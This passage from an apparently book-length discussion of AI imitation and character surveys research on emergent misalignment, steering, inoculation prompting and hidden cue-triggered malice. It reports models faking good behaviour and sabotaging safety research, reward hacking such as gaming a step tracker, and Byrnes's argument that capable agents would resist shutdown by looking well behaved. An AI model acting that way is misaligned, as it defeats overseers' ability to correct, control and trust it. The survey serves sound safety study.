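A cruelty vector is built so that its opposite end is the absence of cruelty, which could mean kindness or just bland politeness. Aristotle's people who are neither good nor bad would be at the same end as the saints. The textbook reports that other researchers extracted separate vectors for the two poles of each of the five broad personality traits that psychologists use, making ten in all. Five would have been enough if the poles were always exact opposites. Evans himself warns that a vector for evil gives control over the behaviour without explaining the model's whole idea of evil.

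Experiments by Vetter and colleagues suggest that a vice and a trait that opposes it can be separate features of a model rather than two ends of one scale. In the badly trained Gemma 2, turning down a feature for megalomaniacal declarations cut misaligned answers to about 1%. After bad medical training, turning up a quite different feature, for polite expressions of uncertainty, cut them from 27.5% to 1.3%. A developer can thus weaken the vice directly or strengthen something that opposes it. However, this separation is partly a product of the tool used to find the features, a sparse autoencoder. Its features normally take only positive values, so it would split a single scale into two features.

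The feature that most strongly causes misconduct isn't always the best one to turn down. In the Gemma 2 and Qwen models, steering away from the strongest feature failed to restore good conduct across all three kinds of bad training. If good and bad conduct were opposite ends of one scale, a feature that causes misconduct when turned up ought to restore good conduct when turned down.

### Naming the bad behaviour during training

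Developers can also try to prevent the spread during training. In *inoculation prompting*, they instruct the model to show the bad behaviour in each training example, and leave the instruction out when they use the model. Tan and colleagues illustrate this with a model trained on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. If each training example begins with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answers other questions in English, often in capitals. The instruction accounts for the Spanish, so the model doesn't learn to use Spanish in general.

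Instructions placed before the training examples can also suppress vices. A model trained on insecure code with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the examples still wrote insecure code but showed far less general malice. The same sentence also reduced malice in models trained on examples of cheating on tasks or on the odd musical tastes. An instruction about code that didn't mention the security flaws had no such effect.

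Tan and colleagues think the instruction makes the bad answer less surprising, so training has less to change. If the model gives an answer probability $p$, training pushes that answer's internal score up in proportion to $1 - p$. Suppose the model would write insecure code 1% of the time after a normal request and 90% of the time after the malicious instruction. The push is then proportional to 0.99 in the first case and 0.10 in the second. In the sum over characters, the instruction has already raised the malicious character's weight, so training doesn't need to raise it for other prompts.

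In one test, researchers first taught a model an invented association, in which "Alice" answers in capitals and "Bob" in Spanish. An instruction that relied on such an association worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned it. So the method depends on the model knowing what the instruction refers to. A model that had never read about malice might get no protection from the word "malicious", and a developer who filters a vice out of the training data may lose one of the better tools for containing it.

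Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) developed the method independently in *Inoculation Prompting* and tested whether it preserves the useful part of the training. In one test, which comes close to separating a skill from a vice, they trained a model on Reddit replies that were both persuasive and abusive, adding instructions to be mean or disrespectful. Four of the five instructions produced a model that was less abusive than one that was only asked to behave well when used, and the effective ones made it slightly more persuasive. A language model judged the persuasiveness, and its ratings may simply favour polite arguments.

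The method can be sensitive to wording. In an experiment on sycophancy, Wichers and colleagues trained a model with instructions to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct, which made it less likely to agree with wrong answers afterwards. Changing "behave" to "respond" removed much of the benefit. Instructions that brought out a behaviour more strongly before training generally suppressed it better afterwards, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 across four cases.

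*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes an Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues that tested the idea in conditions closer to real development. Models that learned to cheat on programming tasks through reinforcement learning went on to fake good behaviour and sabotage safety research. Telling them during training that cheating was acceptable mostly prevented the faking and sabotage, although they still cheated. Another group found no measurable benefit from the same kind of instruction, but Jose and Stastny reproduced the benefit in a 70-billion-parameter model.

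Jose and Stastny mainly tested whether a developer could give the same reassurance in advance, through documents. They trained a model on about 56,000 invented articles presenting such cheating as a useful way to find weaknesses in tests. Afterwards, the model spoke well of cheating, defended that view in debate and approved of its own cheating answers. When they then let it learn to cheat, it became more misaligned than a model that had never read the articles. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other model.

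However, when the researchers wrote articles linking this kind of cheating with particular ethical opinions, models that later learned to cheat adopted those opinions. Breaking the old link between cheating and general badness was much harder than creating this new one, perhaps because the old link is so common in human writing. The model's stated opinions were a poor guide to how later training would change it, much as Baines's charter models could recite rules they no longer followed.

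### What returns with the right cue

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that the 120 examples of secure code repaired GPT-4o as thoroughly as they seemed to. The researchers trained GPT-4o and a newer model, GPT-4.1, on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest conversation. The models could seem fine when asked ordinary questions, but they gave malicious answers again when asked to reply in the form of a Python string, which resembles the code in the bad training data.

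Diluting bad data with good data had the same weakness. In one experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes containing a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. When asked how to make a quick buck, the trained GPT-4o never gave a misaligned answer. It gave one 4.3% of the time when the question was about the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The misalignment had spread beyond recipes, but it appeared only when the prompt involved fishing or the sea.

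In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary conversation. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in the usual test. When the prompt asked for a Python string, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22% of the time.

Inoculation also left triggers. The instruction used in training brought out the malice afterwards, as expected, but so did harmless instructions with a similar form and even instructions that meant the opposite. Training the model on its own answers, or including written reasoning in the examples, weakened this effect but did not remove it. These conditions are closer to how companies train their models, so the problem may be smaller in practice than in most of the experiments.

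The fraudster came back after a few suspicious lines, but here the cue may be as innocent as a fishing trip. A developer who knows which training examples were bad can test the model with cues taken from them, but one who never noticed the bad examples has no obvious place to start.

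## What follows for keeping or abandoning imitation

If a question about a fishing trip can bring back malice that a developer thought was gone, the developer might reasonably wonder whether to train a model to imitate people at all. The methods described so far all keep imitation and try to control the vices that come with it. A developer could instead build a system that learns about people without writing like them, or one that learns mainly from the results of its own actions.

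### Five choices

Each choice involves accepting some of the four premises and denying others. The premises are that (1) virtue requires recognizing vice, (2) recognizing vice requires predicting it, (3) an imitator learns to predict vice only from text about it, and (4) anything that can predict a vice can be made to act it out.

| Choice | What happens to the vices | What happens to the virtues | Premises |
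|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate filtered text | Rarer, but they return with enough prompting | Judgment of vice weakens, often only a little | Relies on 3, hopes 1 or 2 is weak |
| Imitate everything, then suppress the vices | The model still knows them, and some return on cue | Mostly survive, unless the suppression is strong | Accepts 1 to 3, denies 4 |
| Imitate everything, with vice labelled or given to other characters | The model can write them, but the assistant seldom does | The assistant learns them from examples | Accepts 1 to 3, denies 4 for the assistant only |
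| Model people without copying them | The system knows them and describes them when asked | Judgment and accuracy survive, but the system does little that could be kind | Accepts 1 and 2, tries to block 4 by design |
| Learn mainly from experience | The system doesn't copy them, but may acquire its own | The system doesn't copy them either | Accepts 1 and 2, denies 3 |

Filtering for deceit removes the vice only if premise 3 is roughly true, because a model that can work out how to deceive people from its general knowledge of them doesn't need the deleted text. But if premise 3 is true, premises 1 and 2 imply that filtering also removes the model's ability to judge deceit. The developer has to hope that recognising a vice takes much less text than practising it. Something like this happened with moderate toxicity filters, but deceit is a harder case.

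Suppression works only if premise 4 is false in practice, and Wolf and colleagues' theorem implies that this is hard to achieve completely. Giving the vice to other characters requires less, since the model can keep its ability to write an embezzler as long as the assistant doesn't behave like one. The main weakness of this choice, which the premises don't cover, is that a small amount of later training can change which character the assistant resembles.

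A developer can also combine the choices, for instance by filtering out weapons biology, keeping the crime novels and adding stories about honest assistants.

### A dilemma about leaving

A short argument seems to show that human vices are never a reason to give up training AI models to imitate people. If virtues and vices are inseparable, a developer who gives up imitation loses the honesty along with the deceit. If they are separable, the developer can remove the deceit and keep training by imitation.

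The first half assumes that imitation is the only source of virtue. If some other kind of training could produce an honest system, that system might be harder to turn into a liar than an imitator is, since premise 4 is only about imitators. Inseparability would then be a good reason to abandon imitation, because it would apply only to imitators. Some jobs also need very little virtue. Steven Byrnes, who fears ruthless AI more than most people do, is content to have ruthless programs play chess and design computer chips.

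The second half treats separation as free and complete, which none of the experiments supports. A developer has to compare something like

$$V - C - pH \quad \text{with} \quad V' - p'H'$$

Here $V$ is the value of the imitator's work, $C$ is the effort of separating out the vice, $p$ is the chance that some vice gets through, and $H$ is the harm it then does. The primed letters are the same quantities for a system that doesn't imitate. The dilemma covers only the extreme cases, where removing the vice reduces $V$ to zero or where $C$ and $p$ are both zero. Real models fall in between, like Li's strongly steered model, which became less toxic but also less competent.

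Between these cases, the right choice depends on what the assistant is used for. A rare lapse may be tolerable if the worst result is a rude remark, but not if the assistant can move money out of pensioners' accounts. The comparison also requires an estimate of $p'$, and nobody has a good one for a general assistant trained without imitation.

The dilemma also leaves out the main reason people want to abandon imitation, which is that they think it limits what AI can do. That concern doesn't depend on whether vice can be separated from virtue.

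### Deceit remains after imitation goes

A system that gives up imitation still has to understand lying if it deals with people. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes a health assistant that learns from its own experience. Before it recommends a gym or a podcast, it predicts how the user's heart rate and sleep will change and what the user will say next. But users may lie to it about having exercised, as people do to doctors. An assistant that believes them will misjudge why the gym isn't helping, and may recommend more exercise.

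Another of their examples is a language tutor whose reward comes from the user's Spanish exam results. A student who copies from his neighbour raises the reward without learning any Spanish, so a tutor that can't recognise cheating will overestimate how well its lessons work. Premises 1 and 2 therefore apply to these systems as much as to a language model.

Premise 3 does change, because an agent no longer has to learn about vice from text. But learning about fraud from experience can do a lot of harm. Plato wanted a judge to learn about evil by watching other people. An agent without books would have to watch its own users lose their savings or try some swindles itself, whereas reading a court report does almost no harm.

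The larger change is in premise 4, the step from predicting conduct to producing it. An imitator writes straight from its predictions. A planner predicts the outcomes of each possible action, including what people will say and do, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. The speaker in the earlier formula chose words in a similar way, by predicting what the listener would come to believe. A planner may predict perfectly that a swindler will ask for a second fee, or how a good nurse would comfort a frightened patient, without being any more inclined to do either itself. It will ask for the fee if its reward is income and nothing else counts against asking.

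### Byrnes on where the decency comes from

Byrnes thinks this second consequence is the dangerous one. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he argues that language models are mostly decent because they imitate people, who are mostly decent. Pretraining turns observations directly into behaviour, so a model that has seen the letter "a" in some context will write "a" in that context. He says nothing in the brain works like this, because predicting the sound of someone else's voice is a different operation from moving your own mouth.

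According to Byrnes, people copy each other because they want to. A teenager may take up skateboarding when someone she admires does it, and lose interest when someone she despises does.

To show what a mind without social instincts would learn from watching people, Byrnes describes a man called Ahmed who queues and gets ice cream. The observer learns that queueing leads to ice cream and that Ahmed wanted some, but this doesn't make the observer want to queue unless it already likes ice cream. Knowing more about Ahmed's mind wouldn't change that, since hunters and soldiers also work out what their targets are thinking. Byrnes expects an AI that gets its aims from rewards to see people this way by default, as complicated mechanisms that can help or get in the way, and to deceive them when that serves its aims, even without human examples to copy.

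His argument fits the evidence on psychopaths, some of whom can describe decency accurately without caring about it. It also makes premise 4 look less like a flaw, because the mechanism that lets a prompt turn a base model into a swindler also lets post-training turn it into a considerate assistant with fairly little effort.

Byrnes says that 99% of the explanation for a language model's skilful output is that a person would have written it in similar circumstances. He supports this with invented numbers for a difficult mathematical proof. The chance of a correct answer is 1 in 10^50 before any training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on human preferences, and 30% after reward training on problems with checkable answers. By these numbers, pretraining accounts for 47 of about 49.5 tenfold increases, or 95%.

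But changing how a model behaves takes a much smaller adjustment than changing what it can do. Cutting the fraudster's weight from 2% to 0.02% takes only two tenfold reductions. Later training could therefore add very little to a model's abilities and still largely determine which character it acts as. Byrnes partly allows for this. He thinks training on human preferences mostly removes incoherent and grumpy behaviour, leaving sincere and feigned niceness in the proportions that pretraining gave them, and that reward training on tasks can add vices. He also grants an objection from a reader of his later post, that his rule of thumb may stop being true as companies use more reward training.

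Cohen and Hutter also defend imitation in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that even advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction, and they answer six counterarguments, most of which involve a subroutine inside the imitator going wrong. But an imitator that is safe in this sense could still write the inheritance letter.

### Whether decency can outlast imitation

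Byrnes defends imitation but is pessimistic about the future. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he argues that there are only two known ways for an AI to do impressive things. It can imitate people, or it can search for whatever actions bring about the outcomes it wants, which he calls consequentialism. He thinks language models that keep relying on imitation will never get far beyond what people have written, and that a different kind of AI will. If someone does get language models that far, he thinks it will be by making them consequentialists. Either way, he expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to be ruthless unless somebody invents a way to prevent it.

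He illustrates this with a sealed box in which millions of AIs live for the equivalent of thousands of years. People invented farming, writing and linear algebra without outside help. To make similar progress, the AIs would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep, or their errors would pile up. He thinks they could judge ideas only by their results, so over the centuries whatever worked would replace what they had learned in pretraining.

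Commenters doubted that imitation and ruthless consequentialism are the only options. One suggested that an AI could imitate the way people invent things, including their social instincts, since human inventors pursue results without usually being ruthless. Byrnes replied that a language model can imitate a person before or after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, but not the process of learning it. He thinks that a model that had read 1,000 students' diaries would learn the subject and the usual misconceptions, but still couldn't invent a new field.

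Another commenter disagreed and proposed continuing to train the AI's character throughout. Suppose a model learns from 10 trillion tokens of human text in pretraining and then from 990 trillion tokens it generates itself. Human text is then 1% of its training data, and that share keeps shrinking as training continues. But if 5% of the later material is training in good character, character training stays near 5% of the total however long the process lasts. The commenter thought this had a more than 50% chance of keeping the AI nice, but was less confident about superintelligence.

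Whether 5% is enough depends on what is in the other 95%. A similar share of safety examples kept Minder's models safe through a chemistry course, but nothing in a chemistry course rewards bad conduct. In Baines's shipping experiment, a much smaller share of profit-first examples undid the training in fairness. If the AIs in the box learn from results that sometimes reward cheating, a small share of good examples might not be enough to counter them. Nobody has run anything like the box, and both experiments were very short by comparison.

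### Explaining people without copying them

Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop the methods behind modern AI, and his colleagues have proposed a system that would predict people's behavior without acting on its predictions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls it the Scientist AI. It would form causal theories to explain the data it has observed, then use them to estimate the probability of each possible answer to a question.

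A base model doesn't pursue goals of its own either, but it models human language, whereas the Scientist AI is supposed to model the world that people talk about. The Scientist AI would have no lasting aims or awareness of its own situation, and it could only compute probabilities. Its designers say that removing one of the conditions for agency would be enough to keep it from acting as an agent, but they restrict two to be safer.

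In the earlier fraud example, one suspicious line made an imitator continue as a fraudster 38% of the time. Given the same evidence, a Scientist AI would report a 38% probability that the letter is fraudulent. Instead of continuing the text, it would treat the claim about an unclaimed inheritance as an event with several possible causes, including someone trying to collect a fee.

The same approach should help with ordinary mistakes. If most people on a forum repeat a myth, a model trained to imitate them learns to repeat it. A system that explains what people say could instead learn that they believe the myth and separately estimate whether it is true.

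This design accepts that a system needs a good model of vice to judge it, and tries to keep the system from acting on that model. The virtues that remain are mainly judgment and a narrow kind of honesty, the accurate reporting of probabilities. The system could tell the pensioner that her letter is probably a fraud, but it would not call her the next day on its own initiative to ask whether she had paid.

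The main difficulty is that someone can rebuild the imitator from the Scientist AI's answers. A person could ask it how likely a fraudster's next word is to come from the first half of the dictionary, toss a coin weighted by the answer to choose a half, and repeat with the chosen half until one word is left. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, this takes 16 questions per word, or 3,200 for a 200-word letter, which a short program could easily ask. So even if the Scientist AI never acts out a vice by itself, a very simple program attached to it could.

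In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and his colleagues discuss how the system might come to act as an agent, through deliberate changes or by accident, and how to reduce the risk. One precaution is to have the system refuse questions whose answers could be combined into a fraudulent letter. It should be good at detecting them, since its model of the world includes what such letters look like. But the developer would have to add this rule of conduct, because an accurate model of the world doesn't contain it.

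### Reasons for leaving that have nothing to do with vice

In April 2025, Silver and Sutton argued that AI should learn mainly from experience, for reasons that have almost nothing to do with bad conduct. They wrote that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities competently but probably can't go beyond them in the fields that matter most, because new theorems and inventions aren't in the human data. They also thought that strong models had already used up most of the human data that could still improve them, or soon would.

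The best example offered for abandoning imitation is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that won a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 proofs that people had written in a formal language, then generated another 100 million and used a proof-checking program to identify the correct ones. Human proofs made up only about 0.1% of the total. Even so, AlphaProof began with imitation, and it relied on a checker that was always right, which doesn't exist for questions such as whether a letter of condolence was kind.

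They also warn that an imitator inherits people's errors. A system trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago would have explained physical events by the spirits in things, and they say it would have needed contact with the real world to get beyond this. The point seems to extend to morals. Aristotle, whose account of virtue is still useful, defended slavery, and a model trained only on the writing of his time would probably have defended it too. A filter for vice would not have helped, because its builders would not have counted slavery as a vice. This is a moral reason to distrust imitation, but it isn't clear that experience would do better. Experiments can refute a theory about spirits, but it is much harder to say which signal from the environment would have taught a Greek household that owning people was wrong.

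Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to pursue the idea and now runs a London company called Ineffable Intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, he regards language models as fundamentally limited because they are built on human knowledge. Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver* reports that he compares human data to a fossil fuel that offered a remarkable shortcut, and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable fuel.

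Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, Europe's largest seed investment ever. By September it had hired six senior people, four of them Silver's former colleagues at DeepMind. The venture capitalists Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, say the planned system will use no pretraining or imitation, which departs further from imitation than AlphaProof did.

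Richard Sutton has also started a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they want agents that keep learning from their own experience. They call synthetic data "a big mistake", arguing that the world is far more complicated than any simulation of it. If they are right, developers who hope to shape a model's character with millions of invented documents should also worry, though Sutton and Javed are talking about ability, not character.

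### Where an experienced agent would get its virtues

Whether a system trained by reinforcement learning treats people well depends heavily on the reward its developer sets. Silver and Sutton suggest a reward that adapts to each user. If the user asks for help with fitness, the system might combine heart rate, sleep and steps into a score. It would then adjust how it calculates the score based on the user's satisfaction, so that a small amount of human feedback guides a large amount of learning.

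Some virtues would be easier to reward in this way than others. Accuracy has a natural signal because a system's factual claims can be checked later. The nearest signal for kindness is whether people say they are satisfied, and they often say so after being flattered.

Byrnes replies in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that an agent good enough at maximising such a score will find ways to raise it that nobody wanted. If the score counts steps on a wearable tracker, the agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. It could also force the user to exercise without end and stop him from switching the agent off.

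Silver and Sutton partly anticipate this. They say an agent could notice when its behaviour distresses people and change course, and developers could correct a bad reward step by step, before the harm became severe. They add that learning from physical experience takes time, which may slow AI progress. But they concede that long-running agents give people fewer chances to intervene, that systems which don't think in human terms may be harder to interpret, and that nothing guarantees perfect alignment.

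The disagreement is mostly about whether gradual correction keeps working. Byrnes agrees that developers can usually fix today's agents by switching them off, changing the reward and trying again. He expects this to fail once an agent can plan well enough to foresee the correction, because the agent will then try to avoid it and can easily do so by looking well behaved. The objection is strongest for very capable agents. A weak fitness assistant that annoyed its users would lose them, which would give its developers a strong commercial reason to repair it.

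Byrnes thinks virtue without imitation is possible. He says more than 95% of people have innate drives that make kindness and fitting in feel worthwhile for their own sake, so something in the brain must reward these things. A developer who knew how that mechanism worked could perhaps build it into an agent. Byrnes has been working on this for years and says that nobody, including him, has figured it out yet. Even a developer who did would still have to write a reward that distinguishes kindness from flattery, and that reward would need to represent flattery fairly well.
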